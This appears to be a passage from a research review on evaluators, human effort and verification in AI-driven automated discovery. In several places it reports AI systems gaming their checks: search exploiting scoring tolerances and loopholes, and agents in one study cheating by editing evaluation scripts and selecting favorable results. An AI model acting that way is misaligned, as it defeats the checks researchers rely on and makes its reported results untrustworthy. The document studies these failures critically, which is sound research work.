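Feng and colleagues propose two ways to make human contributions visible. The first is a *human–AI interaction card*, which lists who contributed what and in what order. Their card for FirstProof has four main entries: a person pasted in the problems word for word, Aletheia responded, a person supplied a second prompt for checking and formatting the answers, and another model responded. The card links to the complete prompts and outputs.

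They also suggest rating each result separately for autonomy and mathematical significance. Autonomy is rated as primarily human, collaborative or essentially autonomous. Significance runs from level 0 (negligible novelty) to level 4 (a landmark breakthrough). They place three of their Erdős results at level 0, a fourth at level 1, and none of their work above level 2 (publishable research). Separate ratings prevent the common mistake of assuming that a result is important because a machine produced it alone.

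This kind of card suits a proof, where the human contribution may be a single question. In a search like AlphaEvolve's, most of the human work happens before the final run. A card for that run could accurately record that a person supplied an evaluator and the system did the rest, even if the evaluator was the fifteenth version.

The autonomy rating also leaves out human work. One of Aletheia's papers, on constants in arithmetic geometry called eigenweights, is rated essentially autonomous because the AI produced all the mathematics without intervention. That label is reasonable for the work between the question and the proof, but the question came out of earlier work by human mathematicians. They gave Aletheia the general problem only after another model had solved a special case whose answer they knew, and people wrote the final paper.

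Other scales distinguish between pursuing an objective and choosing one. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to research with AI agents, a person still supplies the goals, metrics and constraints at the highest autonomy level, and periodically adjusts the plan. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a language model for mathematics and web research, reserves its fifth and highest level for AI that also identifies the research objectives. Its developers rate their own use of AI separately for each task, and argue that a single rating for the whole project would be misleading. They rated experimentation and deployment at level 4, and the design of the model's architecture and learning algorithm mostly at level 2.

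*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) similarly recommends that AI developers report the level of automation for each category of research task. Anthropic has published only overall shares, such as its estimate that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development. An overall share can hide a line of research in which AI leads every task. California's Government Operations Agency has recommended making similar reporting mandatory.

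Averages would be just as misleading for discovery systems. In the search for cyberattack classifiers, AlphaEvolve generated all of the roughly 2,500 candidates, but people made every decision about the objective, choosing what to measure and how to weight it. How automated the search was therefore depends on whether one counts candidates or decisions about the objective.

### What a minimal record would contain

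No standard yet covers the evaluator's history. Taken together, the gaps in these papers suggest a short list of things to publish with any result from an automated search:

1. The complete final specification, including prompts, tolerances and instance set, and the source of any reused code.
2. Each earlier version of the evaluator that a search run used, with a line on why someone changed it.
3. The number of runs, including abandoned ones, with their model calls, cost and computing time.
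4. The score of the initial program, and the result of an independent check on the winner.
5. Approximate human hours for framing the problem, building the evaluator, diagnosing runs and checking results, including help from colleagues.

Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, proposes that every AI-assisted result come with the strongest claim the evidence supports and a stronger, related claim that it doesn't. For the circle packings, the evidence supports the claim that ten arrangements are valid and beat the listed records, but not the claim that beating them required a language model to evolve the program. The argument is conceptual, and the paper doesn't test whether such statements change how readers interpret results.

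Software can collect most of this record automatically. AlphaEvolve's interface already stores the configuration and running time of every experiment. A better history would also help its users. Some participants in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues struggled to tell their experiments apart, and one asked for a tree showing how each version had changed. Another found that asking the assistant to update one function sometimes destroyed the rest of the evaluation code.

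Human hours are harder to collect. Researchers think about a problem while doing other things, and they may underestimate their hours when they reconstruct them months later. A team that wants to promote its tool also has a reason to report a low figure. But even a rough range would help, because readers can't yet tell from the published evidence whether an evaluator took three hours to build or three hundred.

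## Whether evaluator engineering becomes the bottleneck

If search systems became ten times faster while people wrote evaluators and checked the winners at the same pace, each project would finish sooner, but human work would take up a larger share of its time. Some researchers conclude that evaluator engineering will become the bottleneck of automated discovery, and that beyond some point faster search will hardly matter.

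### A threefold limit

Take a project with 8 hours of specification, 40 hours of search and 12 hours of checking, one after the other. These numbers are invented, but they show how the argument works:

| Search speed | Specification | Search | Checking | Total hours | Human share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 8 | 40 | 12 | 60 | 33% |
| 10 times faster | 8 | 4 | 12 | 24 | 83% |
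| 100 times faster | 8 | 0.4 | 12 | 20.4 | 98% |
| Instant | 8 | 0 | 12 | 20 | 100% |

If search takes up a share p of a project's time and becomes k times faster, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/k) times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Here p is 2/3, so even an instant search makes the project only three times faster.

Better tools for writing evaluators become more valuable as search speeds up. Halving the 20 human hours shortens the original project from 60 hours to 50, or by 17%. Once search is ten times faster, the same 10-hour saving shortens the project from 24 hours to 14, or by 42%.

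The table shows elapsed time, but nobody has to watch the search, so a researcher could specify a second problem while the first one runs. Each problem takes 20 working hours at any search speed, so a researcher can handle two in a 40-hour week. By this measure, people were already the bottleneck before search got faster.

The example also assumes that the human hours stay fixed. They could fall, because a faster search reveals a bad evaluator sooner, and AI systems may take over some of the evaluator writing. They could also rise if the user uses the speed-up to test ten times as many candidates. An evaluator with the same error rate would then produce ten times as many false successes, and 12 hours of checking could become 120.

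### Where systems researchers spend their time

Cheng and colleagues, the Berkeley group that tested search systems on problems such as renting spare cloud machines, surveyed 31 PhD students in computer systems about how they divide their research time. Designing algorithms took 21.5% of it and evaluating them took 20.1%. Search systems automate these two stages. If both became instant, their research would be about 1.7 times faster (1/(1 − 0.416)).

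According to the researchers, search systems do not change how hard it is to choose a problem, build the evaluation framework or write the paper. They expect people to focus on formulating problems and to act more like advisors to AI assistants.

The survey supports a limit on the speed-up, but it doesn't show that evaluators are the cause. The remaining 58.4% includes writing papers as well as choosing problems and building simulators. PhD students may also spend less time choosing problems than their supervisors do.

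Search is already cheap in this field. For the ten problems in their later paper, Cheng and colleagues report runs of one to eight hours, each costing at most $30. All ten together took less than 30 hours and cost at most $185. But for the cloud problem they could reuse a simulator from an earlier paper, and they warn that it is hard to build one that is both cheap to run and faithful to a complex system. Someone who had to build a simulator would probably spend much longer on it than on the search.

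Bäuerle and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about mathematics. They write that discovery is "bottlenecked by the friction of the outer human-AI loop", meaning the cycle of setting objectives, diagnosing exploits and interpreting results. Without recorded hours for each part of that cycle, nobody can calculate a limit like the one for systems research.

### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei makes a more general argument. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, starts from tasks such as sudoku, where checking an answer takes far less work than finding one. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He adds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

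1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. A computer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The score ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

People can prepare a task so that it has some of these properties. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a thorough set of tests does the same for a programming exercise. If Wei is right, this preparation will be most of the work left for people on solvable problems, and much of it is evaluator engineering.

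Wei calls the relationship "proportional" but doesn't measure it. His main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. As he points out, benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This leaves few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. The law is also hard to refute because it covers only solvable tasks, so a defender can say that any unsolved problem has no solution.

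One of Wei's examples is a problem AlphaEvolve worked on, finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1. He says it has all five properties. An evaluator can confirm that a packing is valid, measure the container, and rank two packings, but it can't determine whether a still smaller container exists. The score therefore doesn't show whether AlphaEvolve's record packing solves the problem as Wei states it.

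Preparation also can't speed up every check. Wei notes that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but testing whether it benefits the general population would take years. The experiment itself is slow in fields like this, so a better-written evaluator wouldn't remove the delay.

### When people skip the check

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini et al., 2026) models a similar concern using two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result rises when feedback takes longer and when the experts who can judge it become scarce. For some tasks, verification may no longer be worth paying for even though it is technically possible.

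In their model, people keep using AI despite this bottleneck, and economic pressure leads them to use unverified results and let hidden risks accumulate. The 60-hour example shows why skipping verification is tempting. After a tenfold speed-up, skipping the final check leaves only 12 hours of work, so the project runs five times as fast as the original and appears to break the threefold limit.

The model only partly fits automated discovery. A computer scores the candidates, so the cost of most checking falls along with the cost of search. The rising cost in the model applies to the checking that experts still have to do, such as judging whether a winning program solves the intended problem.

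Expert checking can take a lot of work. In the second round of the FirstProof test, 30 referees reviewed 39 proofs from four AI systems. Each proof had two or three referees, for a total of between 78 and 117 reviews for ten problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the organizers would have to repeat this effort for every new system.

### What companies pay for training environments

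No one publishes prices for discovery evaluators, but a related market gives some idea of the cost. AI companies buy *environments* for reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training reinforces the strategies that scored well. In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this industry for Epoch AI, an organization that studies trends in AI. They report these typical costs:

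| Item | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| One task, including its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A simulated copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Computing used on one task during training | About $2,400 |

At the usual prices, the task accounts for 8% to 45% of a company's combined spending on the task and its computing, excluding the environment. The share appears smaller in total budgets. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while a projection put OpenAI's research computing for 2026 at about $19 billion. These are different companies, but the gap is wide enough that computing probably remains the larger expense.

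A cheap input can still limit production if nobody can make enough of it. One founder told Barber and Denain that maintaining quality while scaling up was the "number one bottleneck", and that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. Another said that guarding a grader against reward hacking takes "many many iterations". Many of the interviewees sell environments, so they have a reason to stress the difficulty of the work.

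Closing loopholes carries over from building training tasks to discovery, but other parts of the job don't. A training task has to be solvable, and several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2% to 3% of its attempts. For an open problem, the success rate is zero until someone solves it. A bad grader also does less damage in training, where it is one among thousands, than in a discovery run that depends on a single evaluator.

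Discovery evaluators therefore probably cost more than training tasks. Similarly, according to a conversation published by Mechanize, a company that sells environments, AI companies pay more for each test case that researchers use to measure their models than for a training task, because they need fewer test cases and want less noise.

Epoch AI's call for open mathematics problems, posted on the mathematics education site 3Blue1Brown, is closer to discovery. Contributors supply a history of the problem, a precise statement, and a program that checks solutions, with documentation and test cases. Epoch pays by the amount of work, which usually depends on how complex the checking program is.

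### Reusing an evaluator

The 8 hours of specification in the first example produce one evaluator, which can serve many problems. If ten problems share it, and adapting it to each one after the first takes an hour, the average specification time falls to 1.7 hours per problem. The 12 hours of checking for each problem may not fall in the same way.

Companies that repeatedly optimize the same systems have the most to gain. In a May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues report that Google regularly uses AlphaEvolve in designing its AI chips. They also say it took two days to help find better rules for deciding what a computer keeps in its cache, or fast temporary memory. A similar result had previously taken months of intensive human effort. But they don't say how long it took to prepare the evaluator. If the earlier effort included building a simulator that AlphaEvolve then reused, the comparison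 overstates the time saved.

### One checker for 68 problems

Proof checkers are the extreme case of reuse, and they also make it possible to test whether easy checking leads to solutions. On September 1, 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or helped make popular, all of them open in August. Each is a statement in Lean, and an AI system has to prove or disprove it. A program called Comparator checks every answer as follows:

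1. The AI system works in a sealed container, and only the text of its proof leaves that container.
2. Comparator compiles the proof in a second container, with no network connection.
3. It checks that the theorem, and every definition the theorem depends on, is identical to a trusted copy.
4. It rejects proofs that use any assumption beyond Lean's three standard axioms.
5. It runs the whole proof again through Lean's kernel, the core program that verifies each step.

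No one had to write a scoring function or choose a tolerance for any of the 68. Adamczewski and Bloom contrast this with an earlier Epoch benchmark of 50 open problems, each with its own checking program. They describe those programs as labor-intensive and error-prone. In July 2026, Epoch removed two of the problems because their checkers would not have detected correct solutions reliably enough.

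The Erdős problems were hard to solve even though their solutions were easy to check. Epoch gave five models one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, Astra raised its total to five. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total.

Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that a solution costs about $10,000, based on $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate. If an expert's time costs $150 an hour, one attempt costs more than stating and reviewing the problem when that work takes less than two hours. The researchers don't report how long the work took, but they can reuse each statement for every later attempt.

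The number of solved problems then rose quickly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had solutions by October 29, many of them from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch counts solutions from any source, with or without AI, so 17 isn't a benchmark score. The problems had been just as easy to check in August, when none had a known solution, and 51 were still unsolved in October. This suggests that the difficulty was in finding proofs. The quick rise also gives Wei's prediction some support.

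Part of the difficulty may come from having to translate the AI system's argument into a form the Lean checker accepts. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, the ordinary proof was 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof used. Some of the failed attempts may therefore have contained a good idea that the model couldn't formalize within the budget.

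The benchmark includes Erdős's polygon problem, where AlphaEvolve had exploited a tolerance by bunching the corners together. The Lean version has no tolerance, but it also gives no credit for near misses, so a search that depends on a gradually rising score would have nothing to guide it. Astra solved other problems on the list without such a score, presumably because it could identify promising partial arguments on its own. If more systems can do this, people will need to spend less time designing partial credit.

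The human work went mainly into choosing and wording the questions. Thomas Bloom selected the 68 problems from 652 open problems on his website, and when a problem was vague, he picked the version that best captured its spirit. Fifty of the Lean statements came from an existing public library. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. At launch, Epoch said that its staff were not Lean experts and that it was seeking further review.

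People also have to understand a proof after it passes. Astra used sequences of matrices to disprove a 1931 problem, the first on Bloom's site. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom reworked it using lattices, or regular grids of points, which he found more natural. Adamczewski and Bloom also stress that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not find them, and that finding the right question is often the harder part of mathematics.

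### AI systems that do AI research

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment from Anthropic's fellowship program in which people set the goals for AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The goals were to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in smaller language models, including deception and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's false belief. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them.

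The researchers chose the ten behaviors and three to five benchmarks for scoring each one. They also chose a hidden benchmark for each behavior, tests of general ability, and the scoring formula. For each benchmark, the formula calculates the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that the new model has closed. A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, has closed half the gap. The final score is the geometric mean of these fractions, so it is zero if there is any benchmark on which the model doesn't improve.

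Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. With at least four benchmarks for each of ten behaviors, they would have read about 2,000 items if they checked each benchmark separately. At an assumed two minutes per item, the reading would take 67 hours and cost about $10,000 at the $150 an hour they paid outside researchers.

The agents cost about $4 an hour each in model calls. Running five for the full 48 hours would cost $960 per behavior, or $9,600 for all ten, not counting the processors for training. On these assumptions, reading the benchmarks cost about as much as running the agents. Later projects can reuse the benchmarks, so human work could make up a much smaller share of those projects.

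Thirty runs that started from an experienced researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. The choice of benchmarks mattered more than the starting idea, since methods developed on only one benchmark didn't generalize. The best agent methods beat the best human ideas for all seven behaviors where the researchers compared them. But the comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas and each agent result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

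The evaluator's test of general ability could miss sizable losses. According to Chen and colleagues, it rejected a method only if the drop in ability was statistically clear, and at their sample sizes a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 percentage points could pass. The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. If the changes were independent noise, the chance of ten drops would be about one in a thousand. Some cases share a starting model, so they aren't fully independent, but the pattern still suggests a real loss that a larger test might have caught.

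Chen and colleagues point out that their agents have nothing to optimize when a type of failure has no benchmark. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) studied questions that are hard to score automatically. They gave agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The papers' original authors graded the results.

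The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. They may have needed a score to guide them, or they may have lacked the research ability to succeed even with one, and two papers are too few to tell which. The graders had also answered the same questions, so they might have undervalued approaches that differed from their own.

OpenAI stated in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities. That statement doesn't show whether setting them slows the research down. Choosing a priority may take an afternoon, while building a good test for it takes months.

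### Evidence that would decide the question

A team could record the hours it spends on specification, search and checking for similar problems before and after switching to a faster search system. If its projects speed up almost as much as the search, people aren't the bottleneck. If a tenfold faster search makes projects only two or three times faster, as in the 60-hour example, human work is probably limiting them. The team would also have to report whether it checked its results as carefully as before.

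To separate the effect of a better evaluator from that of a better search, researchers could run an old and a new model on the same problems, each with the first and the final version of the specification. In a similar case, Gideoni and colleagues found that every search method they tried on the uncertainty inequality was stuck at the same value until they changed the form of the function, which favors the bottleneck claim. On the Erdős problems, Astra succeeded where older models had failed with the same statements and checker, which counts against the claim. Because these cases point in different directions, the experiment would need a broad sample of problems.

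Companies that run many searches could also report whether they are short of processors or of finished specifications, and how often a new problem needs a new evaluator. Outsiders could track how often later checks overturn announced discoveries. If people respond to the bottleneck by skipping verification, as Catalini and colleagues predict, that rate should rise as search gets cheaper.

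## Whether AI can write evaluators that deserve trust

If people take too long to write evaluators, AI could write them instead, and some systems already do part of this work. A model can draft an evaluator from a description, look for loopholes in it, make it run faster, or decide what it should measure. The evidence is much better for some of these tasks than for others, mainly because researchers can grade an AI-written evaluator only if they have something more reliable to compare it with.

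### Errors in human-written tests

An AI-written evaluator can contain errors and still be as good as those people write. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI systems repair real software and tests are used to check each repair. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark, and reported that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct repairs. That is about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark is faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a corrected edition of its mathematics benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

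These rates come from benchmarks, so they don't apply directly to discovery evaluators. Benchmark authors write tests for hundreds of problems, whereas someone preparing a long search run may spend days on one evaluator. The SWE-bench audit also covered only problems that models often failed. It was therefore unlikely to find overly lenient tests, which are the greater danger in a search run, because models tend to pass them.

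### Drafting an evaluator from a description

AlphaEvolve's setup assistant drafts an evaluator from the user's description. Bäuerle and colleagues report, without giving an error rate, that in Google's internal tests neither the user's first description nor the assistant's first draft was always fully correct. In many cases the user had left out details, and the draft had the same gaps. The mathematicians in their study expected to make corrections. One deliberately put little thought into the first description because it seemed easier to correct the assistant's guess.

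This works only if the user can recognize a wrong guess. The assistant also writes code that draws each candidate, so users who don't read Python can check the results by eye. But if the assistant has misunderstood the problem, the picture may be wrong in the same way as the score. Users who could not make progress without the assistant gain the most from an AI-written evaluator, but they are also the least able to audit it. One participant said they "would have never really gotten anywhere" without the assistant.

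Researchers have measured AI drafting more precisely for *formal specifications*, which state in a logical language what a program must do. A formal specification serves as an evaluator because a verification tool can try to prove that a program meets it. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested AI drafting on 557 samples, each pairing a written requirement with a C program. A model wrote a formal specification from the requirement, and the method accepted the program only if the tool could prove that it met the specification.

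The method rejected many correct programs. Some of the formal specifications had syntax errors, the tool couldn't verify others, and some didn't match the requirement. Even after the researchers excluded the cases with syntax errors, the method's verdicts correlated negatively with whether the programs were correct, so random guesses would have done slightly better. HoarePrompt, which uses no formal specification, recognized far more of the correct programs with every model the researchers tried.

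A search can still succeed if it loses an occasional good candidate, but a formal specification that misstates the requirement may reject every correct solution the search produces.

A formal specification can also be too weak. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list. A correct program passes verification, but so does one that returns the largest number plus one. *Spec-Harness* (2026) therefore tests whether a specification accepts valid behavior and rejects buggy behavior. It tests the conditions on a program's input and output separately, so each failure points to a particular repair.

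*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests AI-written formal specifications against buggy behavior found by people. Its test cases come from "hacks" on the programming-contest site Codeforces, where contestants look for inputs that break one another's programs. The AI-written specifications often accepted wrong answers. But for at least 86% of the problems, at least one of the tested models wrote a specification that passed every test. Because that figure takes the best result from a group of models, a user with one model and one attempt should expect a lower success rate.

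In the same benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed 191 of its own formal specifications that compiled but failed at least one test, and approved 49 (25.7%). Suppose a model drafts 100 evaluators, half of them wrong, and reviews them with this error rate. If it approves all 50 good ones, it also approves about 13 bad ones, so roughly one in five approved evaluators is wrong.

Models may be worse at writing formal languages because they have fewer examples to learn from. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) counts only a few hundred public modules for TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave, compared with millions of samples of C, Python and Java. Most discovery evaluators are in Python, so models may draft them more reliably than these results suggest. But none of these studies tested the drafts in a search run. A formal specification that passes every test in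 a benchmark may still have a loophole that a search would find by trying thousands of candidates.

### Looking for loopholes before the run

When a user tests a setup in AlphaEvolve's interface, a *critique agent* checks it for known kinds of reward hacking. Its instructions describe patterns that the AlphaEvolve team had seen during development. Bäuerle and colleagues say the agent was effective at catching common exploits before a run began, but new ones still often emerged during runs.

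A record of past exploits covers only what somebody has already seen, so it helps most with exploits that recur across problems. Once somebody has seen a candidate fake the length of a list, the critique agent can warn every later user to check for it. The agent is less likely to foresee that a polygon's corners might bunch together until their distances look equal, because that exploit depends on the geometry of one problem.

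The researchers call many of their tools "simple first cuts" and say that the evidence that the tools work is limited. They could test the critique agent on the evaluators in their logs by showing it the original version of each evaluator that a search later exploited and counting how many of the exploits it predicts. They would also have to count its warnings about evaluators that no search exploited, since users will ignore a critic that objects to everything.

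Another approach is to try to refute the candidates. *EPOCH* (Guo, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system of the same name in which every proposal includes a hypothesis about why it works and a test that could refute that hypothesis, such as an extreme input or a search for a counterexample. Each test ends in support, refutation or no decision, and a candidate passes only if the result is support. At the end, the system freezes the winner and tests it again, and this result can't influence the selection.

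On 12 programming tasks, EPOCH averaged 0.65 during development, 0.12 more than its strongest competitor's 0.53. On unused test inputs for seven tasks, its average lead over that competitor was only 0.04. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because the two comparisons cover different sets of programs. But on one task where EPOCH had made some of its largest gains during development, it was 0.27 behind on the unused inputs.

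Guo and colleagues also removed EPOCH's parts one at a time on six other tasks. Without the attempts at refutation, the average score fell by about 42 points out of 100. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because on each task the scale gives the best of the five versions 100 and the worst 0, however small the real difference between them. The scores also measure how well the candidates performed, not how many false discoveries the refutation step prevented.

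### Making a trusted checker faster

The best evidence that AI can improve an evaluator comes from a case where people already had a correct one, but it was too slow. In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) used AlphaEvolve to prove that certain problems are hard to solve even approximately. One is MAX-4-CUT, the problem of dividing a network's vertices into four groups so that as many edges as possible run between different groups.

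Proofs of this kind rely on a *gadget*, a small network that translates one piece of a known hard problem into the new problem. A better gadget gives a stronger theorem. To score a gadget, the evaluator must consider every way of assigning its vertices to groups. For 19 vertices and four groups, that is 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion assignments.

The researchers asked AlphaEvolve to speed up this evaluator before using it to search for gadgets:

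1. They created a set of test networks from 20 random models.
2. They scored each version of the checker by the largest network size it could handle in an average of one second.
3. They required each version to give the right answers on the test networks.
4. They had a separate language model judge whether the code was correct.

The researchers' biggest challenge was to stop AlphaEvolve from producing a fast checker that gave wrong answers. Neither the test networks nor the judge caught every incorrect checker alone. The researchers inspected the code themselves and found that the two together were enough to prevent the problem.

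The original checker was too slow to supply the correct answers for tests on large networks, so the researchers used earlier AlphaEvolve checkers that had already passed. An error could therefore spread from one round to the next. If a checker that works up to 12 vertices is wrong about some rare type of network, it supplies wrong answers for the next round, and a correct successor would fail.

The final checkers were about 10,000 times faster than the originals. The MAX-4-CUT checker took around one second for a gadget with 19 vertices, so the original would have taken nearly three hours. Scoring 1,000 such gadgets one after another with the original would take almost four months. With the faster checker, AlphaEvolve found a gadget which implies that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 98.7% of the best possible division, assuming the standard conjecture that P and NP differ.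 The previous limit was 98.83%.

The theorem doesn't depend on the fast checker. Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan report in *AI as a research partner* (2025) that they verified the final gadgets with the original brute-force method. That method takes three hours, which is too long for checking every candidate but acceptable for a final check.

This recheck catches a gadget that the fast checker overrates, but it can't catch a good gadget that the fast checker underrates, because the search would have discarded it. An error in the fast checker therefore can't invalidate the published theorems, but it could have hidden a stronger one.

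The same arrangement would suit many other problems in which a short but slow calculation defines the score. The AI system changes only the evaluator's speed, and people can test the new version against the slow one. They have no such test when the AI system also decides what the evaluator should measure.

### Forty-two objectives for one problem

*Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra, 2026) argues that a discovery system should revise its objective while it searches. Its example is a solver for 3-SAT, the problem of setting many true-or-false variables so that they satisfy every condition in a long list, where each condition involves three of the variables. The researchers used *planted* instances, which are generated around a hidden solution.

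Choosing an objective is hard here because a solver that is fast on 100 variables may be far too slow on 1,000, and testing every candidate on large instances takes too much computation. The researchers began with an expert's formula, which fits growth curves to a solver's results on smaller instances and predicts how many steps the solver would need for 2,000 variables. AI agents then wrote 41 more formulas.

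Each formula ranks all the solvers, and the system combines the rankings by weighted vote. The weight of a formula is proportional to

max(median agreement, 0) × 0.9^age.

Agreement is Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. The median covers all the other formulas, and age is the number of rounds since the agents wrote the formula. A formula that mostly disagrees with the others gets zero weight. Another agent, the *meta-agent*, reviews the formulas and can raise or lower their weights.

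The leading solver from this search needed a median of about 655,000 steps on instances with 2,560 variables. A tuned version of the original solver hadn't solved half of its instances after 25 million steps, so its median was more than 38 times as high.

To find out how much the changing objective contributed, the researchers also ran searches with fixed objectives. They compared the searches by *reach*, the largest size at which a solver finished more than half of 100 instances within the step limit. Every search started from a solver with a reach of 453.

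| Objective | New solvers tried | Final reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combined formulas | 166 | 1,280 |
| Combined formulas, no meta-agent | 166 | 905 |
| Expert's formula, first run | 166 | 2,560 |
| Expert's formula, second run | 166 | 640 |
| One fixed formula written by a model | 62 | 905 |
| Share of instances solved at 320 variables | 62 | 453 |

With the same settings, the expert's formula produced the best result in one run and one of the worst in another. One of its solvers needed 497,000 steps at 2,560 variables, fewer than any solver from the combined formulas. Because those two runs varied so much, one run of the combined method can't show whether it is better or worse than the expert's formula. In the original, longer project, it reached 1,810.

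Combining formulas did correct one clear mistake. The expert's formula ranked a solver second out of 414 because its results on small instances happened to fit a favorable growth curve almost perfectly, although nobody had tested the solver on more than 320 variables. The combined ranking put it 172nd because other formulas gave credit for solving large instances.

### Mistakes that agreement can't remove

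Agreement between formulas is only useful if the agents that write them make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues used one model, GPT-5.2, for all their agents, and warn that a majority with a shared bias would reinforce itself. In their final collection, 23 closely related formulas held 74% of the total weight. The meta-agent's review, which might have reduced that share, raised it to 90%.

Several of the AI-written formulas did share an error. They tried to account for failed attempts by adding

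B × u/(1 − u)

to the number of steps, where B is the step limit and u is the share of instances still unsolved. But the test program stopped as soon as more than half of the instances were solved, so successful solvers usually recorded a u of 0.49, however many instances they could have solved with more time. With a limit of 10,000 steps, the formula adds about 9,600 to every such solver. One that takes 1,000 steps scores 10,600 and one that takes 2,000 scores 11,600, so a twofold difference in speed shrinks to 9%.

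The stated goal was to solve hard 3-SAT problems in general, but all 42 formulas scored results on planted instances. When tested on instances without a planted solution, the leading solver was faster than the tuned original on an easier set. On hard instances with 640 variables, however, it needed about 124,000 steps, compared with 71,000 for the original. No formula could have revealed this weakness, because people had fixed the instance set and the agents could only reinterpret its results.

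The researchers also kept the test program out of the agents' reach. In early experiments with fewer restrictions, agents drifted from the goal, selected favorable results, and cheated by editing the evaluation scripts. So even when agents may revise the objective, the evaluation still needs some part that they can't change.

### Objectives that a laboratory can test

In drug design, an experiment can eventually show whether the objective was any good. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu et al., 2025) describes SAGA, a system that adds objectives when it finds problems with its best candidates. Its planner proposes objectives, its implementer writes the scoring code, its optimizer searches for high-scoring candidates, and its analyzer examines the results and reports problems to the planner. Scientists can work with both the planner and the analyzer,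 comment only on the analyzer's reports, or let SAGA run by itself.

For antibiotics, SAGA started with objectives such as high predicted activity against the bacterium *E. coli* and low predicted toxicity. The optimizer alone raised predicted activity by producing molecules that made poor drugs. When SAGA ran by itself, the analyzer found that drug-likeness fell as activity rose, and that many of the best candidates contained chemical groups that the body breaks down quickly. The planner added a score for metabolic stability, and experts later confirmed that the implementer had written it correctly. With the new objectives, more candidates passed a set of computer tests that SAGA hadn't used during the search.

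Du and colleagues then synthesized SAGA's top 28 molecules. Four of them stopped more than 80% of bacterial growth at a high dose, combined with a substance that helps molecules get through the bacterium's outer membrane. Only one of the four did little harm to human cells at its effective dose. That is a reasonable start for a drug project, but it shows that the activity score was wrong about most of the molecules. Adding a score for metabolic stability couldn't have fixed this, because the error was in the original activity predictor.

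The laboratory results also don't show that changing the objectives helped, because the researchers describe no laboratory test of molecules designed under fixed objectives. A second experiment gives more direct evidence about the objective. SAGA designed 24 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) to attach to PD-L1, a protein that tumors use to avoid the immune system, and three of them did. SAGA's combined score separated these three from the rest with a p-value of 0.03, while none of the individual scores did so at the usual threshold of 0.05.

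Three successes are very few for such a comparison. If the successful designs ranked second, fourth and seventh out of 24, for example, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.03. If the last of them ranked tenth instead, the p-value would be about 0.07. A difference this small can't establish that SAGA's score predicts binding better than the scores it combines.

People also did more of the specification than the word "autonomous" suggests. They wrote the overall goals, supplied the first objectives, and chose the type of molecule to search. Du and colleagues say SAGA needs objectives a computer can evaluate, and problems without them would require feedback from experts or an automated laboratory. In chemical plant design, the scores varied more when people were less involved.

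### When the same model writes the test and the answer

The central argument against letting a discovery system write its own evaluator is that a misunderstanding of the problem can go uncorrected. If a model writes its misunderstanding into the evaluator, then writes the candidates, reviews the evaluator for loopholes, and checks the winner, nothing in the system contradicts the mistake.

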